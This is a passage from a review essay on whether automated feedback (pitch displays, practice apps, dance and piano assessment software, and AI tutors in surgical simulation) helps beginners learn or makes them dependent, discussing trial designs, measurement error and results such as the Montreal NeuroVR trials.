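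Uncorrected delay adds a constant error to timing feedback. Suppose a phone takes 80 milliseconds to register a sound and the app doesn't correct for this. A note played on the beat appears 80 milliseconds late, and turns red if the app only accepts notes within 50 milliseconds of the beat. A note played 80 milliseconds early appears perfect, so the player gradually learns to rush.

Some detectors also need a fairly long stretch of sound to measure pitch. *PitchBench* used one that analyses 256 milliseconds at a time, long enough to cover two semiquavers at 120 beats a minute.

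### What a single camera misses

SkeletonDance, the webcam system for beginner dancers, judges rhythm only by when a leg lifts. It counts a dancer as in time if she lifts her leg on the first beat, even if she rushes the other three steps. Before their study, Eska and colleagues had three people deliberately dance on and off the beat while an experienced dancer checked what the program detected, but they report no error rate. They consider occasional inaccuracies acceptable because the tool is meant for support, not strict assessment, but learners may not make that distinction. Some couldn't see how the clapping related to their movements, and one blamed their own poor sense of rhythm.

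A single camera also records movement in only two dimensions. If a dancer's upright forearm tips 20 degrees towards the camera, it looks only about 6 per cent shorter in the picture (cos 20° ≈ 0.94), and it would look much the same if it tipped 20 degrees away. Software can estimate depth from typical body proportions, but a dancer with unusually short forearms might then get the same false correction every time. A badly placed camera could also cause repeated false corrections. When the dancer turns sideways, her body hides one arm, and the program has to estimate its position.

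Fast movements and forces are even harder for cameras to measure. SkeletonDance analyses only one picture every 50 milliseconds, which is too slow to catch the details of a fast badminton stroke. Even a much faster camera would not directly measure finger pressure, which Tian and colleagues measured with a glove.

### How closely automated judgements match experts

Kumar, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Detection and Analysis of Singing Mistakes for Music Pedagogy*, recorded beginners copying lessons in Indian classical singing. Two teachers each marked the mistakes of their own pupils. The researchers then compared two kinds of program with the teachers' marks. One flagged any moment when the pupil's pitch differed from the teacher's by more than a fixed tolerance. The other was a neural network that had learned from the teacher's marks on other pupils. These are the F1 scores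 for pitch mistakes, in per cent:

| | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tolerance, moment by moment | 44 | 71 |
| Neural network, moment by moment | 76 | 91 |
| Fixed tolerance, whole mistakes | 9 | 15 |
| Neural network, whole mistakes | 39 | 65 |

The fixed tolerance did especially badly on whole mistakes because it broke them into many short fragments. A pupil might see a flicker of red where the teacher heard one wrong note. Even the network's scores may be too favourable, because the teachers had twice reviewed their marks wherever an early version of the software disagreed with them. This could have brought their marks closer to the software's.

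The teachers also had different standards. A network trained on one teacher's marks scored only 70 to 72 per cent when compared, moment by moment, with the other's. The fixed tolerance that best reproduced the stricter teacher's marks was always 12 cents. For the other teacher, it was 20 to 22 cents in two tests and 12 cents in two more. Kumar and colleagues conclude that what counts as an error depends partly on the teacher. Learners using an app with one tolerance for everyone would not see this disagreement.

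*Interpretable Visualization of Expertise-Dependent Motor Skills Toward Supporting Piano Practice* (Kawamura, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Profy, a program that highlights passages a pianist should review. Twenty-one expert pianists marked such passages in 20 short recordings of amateurs playing scales and arpeggios. The program's highlights correlated with the experts' combined marks at 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Given one moment the experts had marked and one they had not, the program ranked the marked one higher about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

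Those recordings came from a quiet room, and Profy also used sensors on the keys. When it used only a microphone, noise with a hundredth of the playing's power moved roughly two-fifths of the highlighted time to other places. When the noise was as powerful as the playing, the new highlights overlapped with the originals little more than random ones would have. Kawamura and colleagues found that the key sensors made the highlights more stable.

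Overall marks seem easier to predict. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MAJEPPA*, compared a program's marks for piano playing with human ratings in three collections of recordings. The average errors were 6, 9 and 16 per cent of the rating scale, with the largest on students' recordings that 33 teachers had rated. But if most players get similar ratings, a program can achieve a small average error just by giving everyone a typical mark. The same program was much weaker at finer distinctions. It correctly picked which of two Chopin competition entrants had advanced further about 60 per cent of the time. Without the sheet music, its F1 score for finding mistakes was between 18 and 33 per cent.

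Human experts don't agree closely either. In *Toward a cognitive framework of expert singing-voice evaluation in bel canto pedagogy*, four experts rated 20 singers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability was 0.40 for a single expert's rating and 0.73 for the average of all four. A program that copied one expert perfectly would therefore often disagree with another. This makes Profy's 0.61 look better, though Profy did a different task and was compared with the combined view of many experts.

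### What the score leaves out

Tone and phrasing are apparently no harder to judge consistently than wrong notes, although disagreement among experts can make them seem like matters of taste. In *Independent practice approaches for expressive piano performance*, three pianists rated recordings without knowing who was playing. The reliability of their average rating was 0.80 for phrasing, 0.75 for tone colour and 0.78 for accuracy. It was much lower only for pedalling, at 0.34.

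Automated tools do less well on qualities such as tone and phrasing. In Kawamura and colleagues' study, experts wrote 407 comments on amateurs' scales, and more of them concerned tone and balance than timing. Profy's highlights overlapped with 63 per cent of the comments on unevenness and 53 per cent of those on timing, but 46 per cent of those on tone and 30 per cent of the few on phrasing. Some of this overlap is chance, since the highlights covered a fifth of each recording. The highlights also show only where a problem is, so a player still has to work out that the problem is her tone.

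Loudness is part of tone and phrasing, but *Learning to Predict Performance-induced Emotion Differences in Classical Piano Music* (2026) notes that software estimates of how hard a pianist struck each key are especially sensitive to recording conditions. *AI in Music Education*, a research review summarized by its author, describes tools that can identify pitch and rhythm faults but have clear limits in expression, interpretation and style.

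Physical strain may not affect the score. A pianist can play every note on time with stiff wrists and raised shoulders, and an app that analyzes only the sound will give her full marks. If she tenses up further to play faster, her score may rise. Automated scoring in surgical simulators has also changed trainees' technique in unintended ways. The dance teachers whom Eska and colleagues interviewed warned that people who train unsupervised may injure themselves, for example by skipping the warm-up.

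All five teachers wanted beginners to get immediate, positive feedback, and one argued that early correction keeps errors from becoming habits. That argument holds only if the feedback is right, because a false correction can become a habit too. All five also thought that such systems should supplement lessons, not replace them. Several said that beginners usually lose the beat because they can't yet coordinate the movement, not because they lack a sense of rhythm. A teacher who notices this can slow the step down, break it into parts or turn off the music, whereas SkeletonDance can only add clapping.

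## How music learners perform when the feedback is switched off

Few researchers have trained musicians with an automated display, taken it away and compared them with musicians who practised without one. Many of these studies involve singers.

*Effects of Visual and Auditory Feedback in Violin and Singing Voice* (Blanco, Tassani and Ramirez, 2021) traces pitch displays for the voice to the Tonoscope, a University of Iowa device that showed singers their pitch as they sang and was on sale by 1915. The first experiments with it reported rapid improvement, but some had no control group.

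### Ten weeks with a pitch display

*Acoustic spectral feedback in vocal learning* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 36 studies, mostly of singers who could see their pitch or other features of their sound on a screen. Zhang's main evidence of dependence in singers is a trial of 48 adults by Paney and Tharp. One group practised for ten weeks while watching their pitch on a display, and did better than the controls during training. Without the display, the two groups scored about the same.

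Blanco and colleagues, describing the same trial, report that both groups saw an accuracy score at the end of each attempt. The controls therefore also had feedback, and the trial tested only what a live display adds to a final score. The display group's lead over the controls was not significant, so the advantage these singers seemed to lose may never have been real.

Even if the lead was real, the display group could lose it without having been harmed by the display. Suppose two groups of singers start with 50 notes in tune out of 100. After ten weeks, the display group gets 80 with the display on and the control group gets 70. The table shows three invented results for a later test without the display.

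| Outcome | Display group | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting benefit | 76 | 70 |
| Lost advantage | 70 | 70 |
| Harm | 62 | 70 |

The display group scores below its practice score of 80 in every row, but as with Anna, this would show dependence only if the group also scored below the controls. Singers who score the same as the controls have learned as much as they would have without the display, so it neither helped nor harmed their learning.

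The groups of singers in Paney and Tharp's study ended roughly level, which is evidence against a large harm but doesn't rule out a moderate harm or benefit. If each group had about 24 people, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

### Singers who did better afterwards

Some earlier experiments found nearly the opposite of what the guidance hypothesis predicts. Blanco and colleagues describe work by Graham Welch, who found in 1985 that children got better at matching single notes when they practised with a live display and also learned whether each attempt was right. The display alone did not help them. In 1989 Welch and others tried a display with whole melodies. People sang less accurately while watching it but improved considerably on later tests.

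Watching a line move across a screen leaves a singer less attention for the next note, which may explain why the display made people sing worse at first. If so, practice scores can also understate what people have learned.

Berglin, Pfordresher and Demorest (2022), in *The effect of visual and auditory feedback on adult poor-pitch remediation*, randomly assigned adults to one of three kinds of 20-minute training. One group could see and hear how its pitch compared with the target. Another practised the same skill with only the sound of its own voice as feedback. The third imitated speech from a foreign-language course. Everyone took a standard singing test before and after the training.

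All three groups improved somewhat, but the training effect was significant only in the group with the display, which gained the most. Its advantage was clearest on four-note melodies. However, this group also heard the target note alongside their own voices, so the display may not account for all of the improvement.

Zhang reports in a review that the training had a clearer "long-term" benefit for people who started out with poor pitch. But the training took 20 minutes and the test came in the same session, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit lasted until the next day. The experiment's abstract compares the three kinds of training and does not mention a difference between weaker and stronger singers. Zhang also credits the paper by Blanco and colleagues to other people and describes its 47 beginners as 32 music majors, so the review's descriptions of individual trials need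 checking against the originals.

Peter Pfordresher's laboratory at the University at Buffalo says on its web page, *Music Education Research*, that training with a visual display has worked in several studies. But in *Effects of pitch range on singing accuracy training* (Pfordresher and Greenspon, 2025), the training and both tests again took place in a single session. A single session can show that people can use what they learned from a display after it disappears, but not how daily practice with one affects them.

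### Finding a note on the violin

Blanco and colleagues tested singing and violin playing in 47 adults with no musical experience. Each adult had to match five neighbouring notes, which they heard as plain electronic tones. On the violin, they found each note by sliding a finger along the string while bowing.

During practice, everyone first tried each note without help. Then 15 people saw their pitch as a green line and the target as a yellow bar, and could adjust until the two met. Another 17 could hear the target played on a violin or sung by a human voice, which should be easier to imitate than an electronic tone. The other 15 could only listen to the electronic tone again. Everyone then tried the note again without help. After practicing all five notes and resting for about five minutes, they took a final test on the same notes in a new order, also without help.

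| | Saw their pitch | Heard a violin or voice |
|---|---|---|
| Error just after help, violin | 15 cents | 169 cents |
| Error just after help, voice | 20 cents | 145 cents |
| Improvement from first to final test, violin | 81 cents | 24 cents |
| Improvement from first to final test, voice | 105 cents | −11 cents |

Errors measured just after people saw the display overstate how much it helped, because people only had to repeat what they had done a moment earlier. The final test is more informative. Beginners on the violin started with an average error of 150 cents. If the display group started near that average, its final error was about 70 cents, several times its error just after seeing the display.

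Even so, the display group improved significantly more than the group that had heard a violin or voice, and the group that had heard only the electronic tone did not improve significantly. The benefit therefore continued after the display was switched off, if only for a few minutes.

This result supports the view that beginners need information they can't yet get by ear. It is a weaker test of the guidance hypothesis, because the study reduced feedback only by removing the display entirely, not by showing it less often or only after beginners had finished playing.

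Smith's *The effectiveness of real-time visual feedback* reports a similar benefit in a trial with 74 saxophone and trombone pupils in the seventh and eighth grades. All practised from a screen that showed printed exercises and played an accompaniment, and a randomly chosen half also saw a tuner. The pupils with the tuner played better in tune at the end. It is unclear from the abstract whether the tuner was hidden during the final test, so we can't tell whether they had learned to play in tune without it.

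### A wrong note in the headphones

*Real-Time Aural and Visual Feedback for Improving Violin Intonation* (Pardue and McPherson, 2019) reports on twelve beginner violinists, ten of them children, who each had four lessons of 20 to 30 minutes. In one lesson they could see how sharp or flat they were. In another they heard their own playing, with its pitch corrected, through a headphone over one ear. Another lesson included both kinds of feedback, and the remaining one had neither.

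The average error was between 18 and 20 cents in all four lessons, with no significant difference. Pardue and McPherson measured it only while the help was available, so the study cannot show whether pupils became dependent on it. The study may also have missed a benefit that would have appeared later, as one did in Welch's experiment with melodies. The pupils looked towards the display only 16 per cent of the time, mostly during scales, so they are unlikely to have come to depend on it.

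A mistake by Pardue, who was the teacher, made the study more informative about false corrections. One girl was playing a minuet in G major from memory, but Pardue had left the system set to A major, so whenever the girl played a G, she heard a G sharp in the headphone. She began playing G sharps, although she had played the piece correctly in earlier lessons. Several times, Pardue stopped her, pointed out the wrong note, played the passage correctly and asked her to try again, but the girl kept playing G sharps.

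When Pardue corrected the setting, the girl moved back towards G, and her average error fell from 40 cents to 22. She had followed the machine rather than her memory of the piece or the teacher standing beside her. However, it is hard to play one note while hearing another, even if you know which is right, so she may not have believed the note in the headphone was correct. She also recovered quickly, and nobody tested whether the wrong notes returned when she practised at home.

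Other pupils also seemed reluctant to doubt the system. Pardue set the wrong key several times, but only two of the twelve pointed it out. When asked whether the display was right about a low note, one pupil with perfect pitch answered, "I think it has to be." The display was wrong, and the pupil had been playing the note correctly. Some pupils may have been too polite to tell the teacher that her equipment wasn't working properly.

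### Keeping the bow straight

A beginner's bow tends to swing in an arc instead of staying parallel to the bridge, the piece of wood that holds up the strings. *Real-Time Sound and Motion Feedback for Violin Bow Technique Learning* (Blanco, Tassani and Ramirez, 2021) reports a randomised trial of displays meant to correct this and to steady the sound. The analysis covered 50 beginners: 24 saw the displays during practice, and 26 did the same exercises with spoken instructions to attend to the same things. The bowing and intonation results come from the same series of sessions, so they aren't two independent experiments.

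While the display group could see their bow's movement on a screen, they bowed about 31 per cent straighter than at the start. On practice attempts without the display, they were still about 15 per cent better. But on the final test, after a short rest, their bowing was no longer significantly straighter than when they began, and they had not improved significantly more than the control group. The display group had again lost its advantage, but it did not end up worse than the control group.

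Loudness showed a different pattern. The display group's loudness tended to become less steady while they watched the display, and more than half agreed that they could not play and watch at the same time. On the final test, however, their loudness had become steadier by about 10 percentage points more than the control group's, a significant difference.

Blanco and colleagues think the type of display explains the contrast. The picture of the bow showed learners what to correct, and they could correct it at once. The sound display only rated how steady the tone was, so they had to work out how to improve it. The guidance hypothesis predicts much the same. But the sound display always came after the bow display, and the two concerned different skills, one of which may be harder to keep. A trial could settle the matter only by testing both kinds of display on the same skill.

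Even with more practice, learners did not clearly keep their improvement once the feedback was off. In 2011 van der Linden and others tested MusicJacket, a garment that vibrates against a violinist's arms and body when the bow leaves its correct path. After six training sessions, novices who had worn it did not bow significantly straighter than the controls when tested without the vibration, according to Blanco and colleagues. *Using Wearable Sensors to Study Musical Experience*, a review, describes the study more favourably. It reports that half of the people trained with the jacket kept their improvement and none of the controls showed a comparable one, but each group had only four people.

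### Sight-singing without the moving marker

The sight-singing trial in *The Effects of Computerized Feedback on Sight-Singing Achievement* (White, 2025) had the longest delay before its final test. White recruited 77 school choir members and saw each of them once a week for five weeks. At each session they sang an unfamiliar melody from the page, reviewed it for about a minute and sang it again. The practice program SmartMusic gave only terminal feedback, marking right notes green and wrong notes red after an attempt was over. One group saw this feedback after the first attempt, a second group saw it only after the second attempt, and a third group never saw it.

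About two weeks after the last session, everyone sang another melody without feedback. Compared with a test before the training, the share of the melody they sang correctly had changed as follows:

| When they saw the coloured notes | Change in score |
|---|---|
| After the first attempt | +4.6 points |
| After the second attempt | −3.6 points |
| Never | +9.4 points |

The choristers as a whole did not improve significantly, and the differences between the groups were not significant either. The group without feedback gained the most, which fits the worry about dependence. But the choristers had seen the coloured notes only five times, which is very little time to learn from them or come to depend on them.

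The feedback did not help much during the sessions either. Choristers who saw the coloured notes between their two attempts improved about 4 points less on the second than those who saw none. This difference was barely significant in one analysis, and the group with feedback had sung better the first time and so had less to correct. White points out that colours on a score are of little use to someone who can't read the score. They can also be confusing, as when one student sang a melody almost correctly but late, in the wrong key or both, and the colours did not make clear what had gone wrong. Some of the marks were doubtful, since SmartMusic and White disagreed on 16 per cent of the notes.

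White suspects that the choristers had come to rely on two other aids in the weekly sessions, a click on every beat and a marker that moved along the score. Many had improved over the five weeks, but perhaps they could not keep their place in the final test, where both aids were absent. The trial could not test this idea because all three groups practised with the click and the marker. White also scored the tests more strictly than the weekly melodies, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

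If White is right, a learner might perform much worse without her app even if she does not need its corrections. The click and the marker guide singers before they make a mistake and do not respond to what they sing, so they are not feedback. Many practice apps combine such guides with red and green notes. A fair test of dependence on the colours would have to leave the guides on during the test, or remove them for everyone during practice as well.

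### The comparison that is missing

Most of these trials compared feedback with no feedback, which helps a singer decide whether to use a display but not whether to choose a live pitch line or a report at the end. Paney and Tharp came closest to testing that second choice, but their display group also got the final score, so it received more feedback as well as earlier feedback.

Zhang found no study of singers that varied the timing of feedback and then tested them after a delay. A graph in Zhang's review shows singers retaining their skill more steadily after terminal feedback than after concurrent feedback, but the values are labelled as illustrative and were not measured in real singers. Zhang proposes a randomised trial to test whether the pattern is real.

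A trial could compare singers who watch their pitch while singing with singers who see the same pitch line only after finishing. Both groups would practise for weeks and then, several days later, sing practised and unpractised melodies without any display. The trial would need about 63 singers in each group, or 126 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. None of the trials with singers, violinists or wind players had more than 77 participants.

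## What trials of AI tutors in surgical simulation show

Surgery, unlike music, has randomised trials in which complete beginners learn a difficult hand skill from an AI tutor, a human teacher or both. Three come from one laboratory at McGill University in Montreal, where medical students practise removing a virtual brain tumour. As in playing the violin, each hand does a different job, and beginners may not notice that they are pressing too hard.

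### From the handles to an instruction

The students work on NeuroVR, a simulator with two handles that resist the hand as tissue would. One handle controls an aspirator, which sucks out the tumour, and the other controls forceps that can seal bleeding vessels. On the practice task, students have five minutes to remove a tumour with as little bleeding and damage to healthy tissue as possible. Fifty times a second, the simulator records 54 variables, such as the positions of the instruments and the size of the tumour.

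The laboratory's first tutor, the Virtual Operative Assistant, compares each attempt with experts' attempts on four measures. An algorithm chose these from 270 candidates because they best separated experts from novices. Two of them, the rate of bleeding and the greatest force on the forceps, concern safety. The other two are the distance between the instrument tips and the acceleration of the forceps. After each attempt, students get sound and video feedback on any measure where the program classes them as novices, but they must reach expert level on safety before they move on to the other two.

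The laboratory's later tutor, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), gives feedback during the operation. Its neural networks were trained on recordings of neurosurgeons and students, and they compare the student with an expert five times a second. The system gives feedback only when the student has been more than one standard deviation from the expert level for at least a second. A voice then gives one of six fixed instructions, such as "Keeping your instruments closer together will improve your performance."

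ICEMS also gives an overall score from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert), which was a main outcome in all three trials. In the two later trials, ICEMS therefore tutored some of the students and scored all of them. Expert ratings are a more independent check. In the first two trials, surgeons who did not know how each student had trained watched recordings of the final task and rated each performance on a seven-point scale called OSATS (Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills).

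### Feedback between attempts

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022), the first trial, randomly assigned 70 students to an AI tutor called the Virtual Operative Assistant, a human instructor or no feedback. The students made five practice attempts, with five-minute breaks for feedback, and then spent up to 13 minutes operating on a more realistic simulated tumour. Because of the pandemic, the instructors watched the students' screens remotely. They chose their advice from a prepared list and did not know which measures the AI tutor used.

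| | AI tutor | Remote instructor | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEMS score, first attempt | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.53 |
| ICEMS score, end of practice | 0.14 | −0.62 | −0.56 |
| Expert rating, realistic tumour | 4.63 | 4.40 | 3.86 |

On the realistic tumour, the AI group's ICEMS score was about half a point higher than the other two groups' scores, a very large lead, but the overall expert ratings did not differ significantly. Neither assessment was neutral, because the ICEMS score included the four measures that the AI tutor taught and the rating scale covered the six qualities that the instructors taught. Still, the AI group did at least as well as the instructors' group on the rating scale, which should have favoured the instructors' group.

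The transfer test used the realistic tumour and gave no feedback, but students took it in the same session as the practice. Fazlollahi and colleagues call it a measure of "skill retention", although there was no delay.

The trial also provides little evidence about live feedback, because the AI tutor gave advice only between attempts and students always operated without help.

### Advice that slowed the other hand

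A year later, some of the same researchers looked for changes that the tutor had not been designed to produce. Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, compared the students from the AI and no-feedback groups with 14 neurosurgeons on 180 measures. They found 52 measures outside the tutor's lessons that changed significantly in the AI group but not in the no-feedback group. They did not correct for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about nine significant changes in 180 tests, so some of the 52 may be false positives, but most are probably real.

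Some of the changes were improvements. Students in the AI group did less damage to healthy tissue and reached the experts' level, although the tutor did not measure this damage. The damage increased in the group without feedback.

But the AI group also became less like the experts on two measures. By the last practice attempt, their dominant hand, which held the aspirator, was moving about 6.5 millimetres a second more slowly than in the group without feedback. The experts averaged 13.5 millimetres a second. The AI group also removed the tumour more slowly, and the gap between the two groups was about a third of the experts' average rate.

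The advice to press less hard, accelerate less and keep the tips together was reasonable on each point, but students could follow all of it by doing everything more slowly and gently. The researchers suggest that advice given after an attempt, such as to use less force, may lead students to hold back throughout the operation instead of only at the moments when they pressed too hard.

Slower surgery may be acceptable if it causes less damage, especially when the surgeon is a beginner. The surgeons who rated the recordings also gave the AI group higher marks for economy of movement than they gave the group without feedback, so the slower movements may have looked controlled.

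A music app could have the same effect. If it marks only pitch, a violinist may start to play more slowly and cautiously because that gets her more green notes. She would not discover the problem by checking the marks by ear, because the app would be marking every pitch correctly.

### Live instructions, then none

In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024) tested live instruction with 97 students in three groups. The first group heard ICEMS instructions as they operated and watched clips of their own errors between attempts. The second had a neurosurgery resident in the room, who could advise them during each attempt and demonstrate afterwards. After each attempt, the third saw only how their scores compared with experts' scores.

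On the fifth practice attempt, the AI group scored 0.33 higher on ICEMS than the group with a resident and 0.27 higher than the group that saw only scores. The paper's abstract reports these differences, but the researchers measured them while the live feedback was still on. Everyone then operated on the realistic tumour without feedback.

| Realistic tumour, no feedback | Live AI | Live teacher | Scores afterwards only |
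|---|---|---|---|
| ICEMS score | −0.23 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Expert rating | 4.30 | 4.11 | 3.47 |

The ICEMS scores no longer differed significantly. In the overall expert ratings, the only significant difference was between the AI group and the group that saw only scores.

The AI group lost its advantage when the instructions stopped, but it did no worse than the students who had never had live feedback, so this is not evidence of dependence. The lead may have disappeared only because the realistic tumour was harder than the practice one. With about 32 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, and it took place in a single 90-minute session.

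The expert ratings are not a very solid check either. The two surgeons' ratings correlated at only 0.26. Their average rating correlated with the ICEMS score at 0.22, which is statistically significant but too low to predict much about one measure from the other. Yilmaz and colleagues nevertheless suggest, based on this correlation, that the two measures might be interchangeable.

The human teaching also had unintended effects. Students with a resident beside them pressed harder with the forceps than they had before any teaching, and their risk of injuring tissue rose. The residents could see the instruments but couldn't measure the force. This supports the argument that machines can give beginners information that is otherwise hard to get, as the badminton glove did with finger pressure.

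### A teacher who can see the tutor's data

In the next trial, reported in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025) used ICEMS to detect errors for all 87 students they analysed, but varied how the students heard about them. One group heard the program's voice, another heard a resident read out the same words, and in the third, a resident saw which error ICEMS had detected and explained it in their own words.

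This trial was a better test of what happens when feedback stops. After four attempts with feedback, students made a sixth attempt on the same practice tumour and then operated on the realistic tumour, both without feedback.

On the fifth attempt, when feedback was on, both groups with a human teacher scored significantly higher than the group with the AI voice. On the sixth, the groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. On the realistic tumour, the group whose teacher had used their own words again scored higher than the AI voice group, by 0.20, and scored 0.18 higher than the group with the scripted teacher. Giglio and colleagues suggest that tiredness may explain the sixth attempt, although the students must have been at least as tired on the realistic tumour. With fewer than 30 students in most groups, a difference could also disappear and return by chance.

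*Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, 2025) reports the measurements behind these scores, including the distance between the instrument tips, which the tutor encouraged students to reduce.

| Distance between tips, in millimetres | AI voice | Teacher, AI's words | Teacher, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
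| First attempt, no feedback | 11.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Fifth attempt, feedback on | 9.9 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Sixth attempt, feedback off | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

The students who had heard the AI voice lost none of their improvement, though they had improved least. Students whose teacher chose the wording lost about a tenth of their improvement, and those whose teacher followed a script lost about a fifth. The forces on the instruments changed little in any group. No group's performance collapsed the way it did in the two-handed experiments when the moving dot disappeared.

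But the trial could not measure dependence, because students had only a five-minute rest before the sixth attempt and no group was assigned to practise with less feedback.

Over the four attempts with feedback, students heard an average of about 49 instructions from the AI voice, 41 from the scripted teacher and 26 from the teacher who used their own words. The group that heard the fewest instructions also learned the most, but this doesn't establish that hearing fewer helped them learn, as the guidance hypothesis would predict. Students weren't assigned to hear fewer instructions. They heard one only when they made an error, so those who improved heard fewer.

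The AI voice gave almost as many instructions per student on the fifth attempt as on the second, while the number in the third group fell by nearly half. Some of the fixed instructions were not very informative. For example, "Try to avoid damaging the healthy brain surrounding the tumor" is of little use to a student who is already trying but doesn't know how.

One resident taught the whole third group, so its results may reflect that person's teaching ability as much as the freedom to choose their own words. The trial shows that a teacher can add something to ICEMS, but every group relied on ICEMS to detect errors, so it doesn't show whether a good teacher would do as well without it. The third group reported more negative emotions, such as frustration, than the AI group and found the task more mentally demanding.

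### The pooled results

*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, June 2026) is a review that combined four studies with 268 participants. AI tutoring raised expert ratings by an average of 0.20 points on the seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39). Hanna and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as low because it depends on one study with a high risk of bias. The gain is smaller than the usual thresholds for a meaningful change. ICEMS scores did not differ significantly.

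The review also found that extraneous mental load was 0.23 points higher with AI tutoring. Extraneous load is effort that does not contribute to learning, such as working out what an instruction means. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support replacing human instructors. Their criteria allowed studies in which AI either replaced or assisted the expert, so the average does not show the effect of either use separately.

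In *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (September 2026), Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues pooled three trials with 281 participants and found no significant difference in skill between AI and human teaching. In one of these trials, by Sun and others with 124 third-year medical students, the average expert rating was 3.90 with an AI tutor and 4.20 with a human one. Shah and colleagues had ICEMS scores from only two trials, the first and the most recent from Montreal, and these had opposite results, so an average of the two means little.

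The September review found a lower overall mental load with AI, but the reduction was significant only for the load that comes from the difficulty of the task itself. Its estimate for extraneous load was too imprecise to rule out the increase found in the June review. The September review also left out the 2024 trial, in which students found the AI's instructions harder to process than a teacher's.

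All three Montreal trials ended on the day they began, so even pooling their results cannot show whether students came to depend on the tutor over weeks of practice. *From generative-AI feedback to sport skill learning* reports a longer follow-up, though in sport rather than surgery. Students who had practised with AI feedback still performed better than a comparison group 14 days later, without the feedback, and there was no detectable difference in how quickly the two groups declined.

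The Montreal trials also never tested whether students would obey a wrong instruction, as inexperienced readers of mammograms often followed false suggestions.

### Doctors who lose their AI

The Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier covers months of AI use rather than 90 minutes. It found that doctors working without AI detected fewer precancerous growths after their clinics had introduced it. According to Sánchez, the confidence interval for this drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

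Even if the AI caused the fall, the result is not evidence about beginners. These doctors were experienced and had a skill to lose, whereas the danger for a beginner is never acquiring it. The AI also highlighted suspicious spots as they searched rather than giving feedback on their performance, so it was more like the marker that moved along the score in White's sight-singing trial than like red and green notes. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from controlling an instrument.

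A newer trial included less experienced doctors. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often each doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

| Examinations with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
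|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more with the AI on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline, adjusting for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill. However, the estimate for the less experienced group is compatible with a moderate gain or loss, and three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

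Even the less experienced doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they were not beginners. But they were still early in their careers, and more than a year passed between the first phase and the last. They might have improved in that time without AI, so their unchanged performance is not entirely reassuring. Only a comparison with similar doctors who never used AI could show whether it had held them back.

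## Whether automated feedback builds or replaces self-assessment

A student surgeon may operate better after a session with an AI tutor without getting better at telling a good attempt from a poor one. Similarly, an app could help a violinist play in tune without making her better at judging her own notes, which she has to do when she plays without it.

One prediction is that the app's display helps a beginner learn to judge her own playing, by giving her a standard for training her ear and her sense of her own body. She plays a note, suspects that it is sharp, sees that it was 25 cents sharp, and gradually learns what 25 cents sounds and feels like. The opposite prediction is that the display keeps her from developing this judgement, because if the colour appears with the note, she doesn't practise deciding for herself whether it is in tune.

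Automated feedback could either build or replace a beginner's self-assessment, depending on whether she forms an opinion before she looks at the feedback. The experiments described earlier support both possibilities. Some of Schmidt's students drifted off target after frequent feedback, apparently without knowing it, but Buekers and Magill's learners recovered better from false figures if they had first seen 400 true ones. This evidence is indirect because it comes from how people moved, not from what they said about their own attempts.

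### Putting a number on self-assessment

A more direct method is to ask learners to estimate their error before they see the true one. Suppose the violinist does this for three notes, with plus meaning sharp and minus meaning flat, in cents:

| | First note | Second note | Third note |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error | +10 | −20 | +30 |
| Her estimate | 0 | −10 | +20 |
| Estimate minus true error | −10 | +10 | −10 |

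There are two ways to average the bottom row:

average bias = (−10 + 10 − 10) / 3 ≈ −3.3

average miss = (10 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 10

The numbers differ because estimates that are too high cancel those that are too low in the bias but not in the miss. Her bias shows only a slight overall tendency to hear notes as flatter than they are, while her miss shows that she is typically 10 cents out on any one note. Someone whose estimates alternated between 50 cents too high and 50 cents too low would have no bias but would judge single notes very poorly.

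Even the average miss can shrink when self-assessment hasn't improved. Suppose she stops listening and answers "in tune" every time. On these three notes, she would miss by an average of 20 cents. If her playing then improves until every note is within 5 cents of the target, the same answer would miss by at most 5 cents. Her self-assessment would seem at least four times as accurate, though she still isn't listening. Researchers can guard against this by checking whether a learner's estimates rise and fall with her true errors, or by having all learners judge the same recordings.

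Many studies of practice tools measure how confident learners feel rather than how accurately they judge themselves. A statement such as "I am sure I can learn this piece" can't show accuracy, because there is no correct value to compare it with.

### Guessing before the answer

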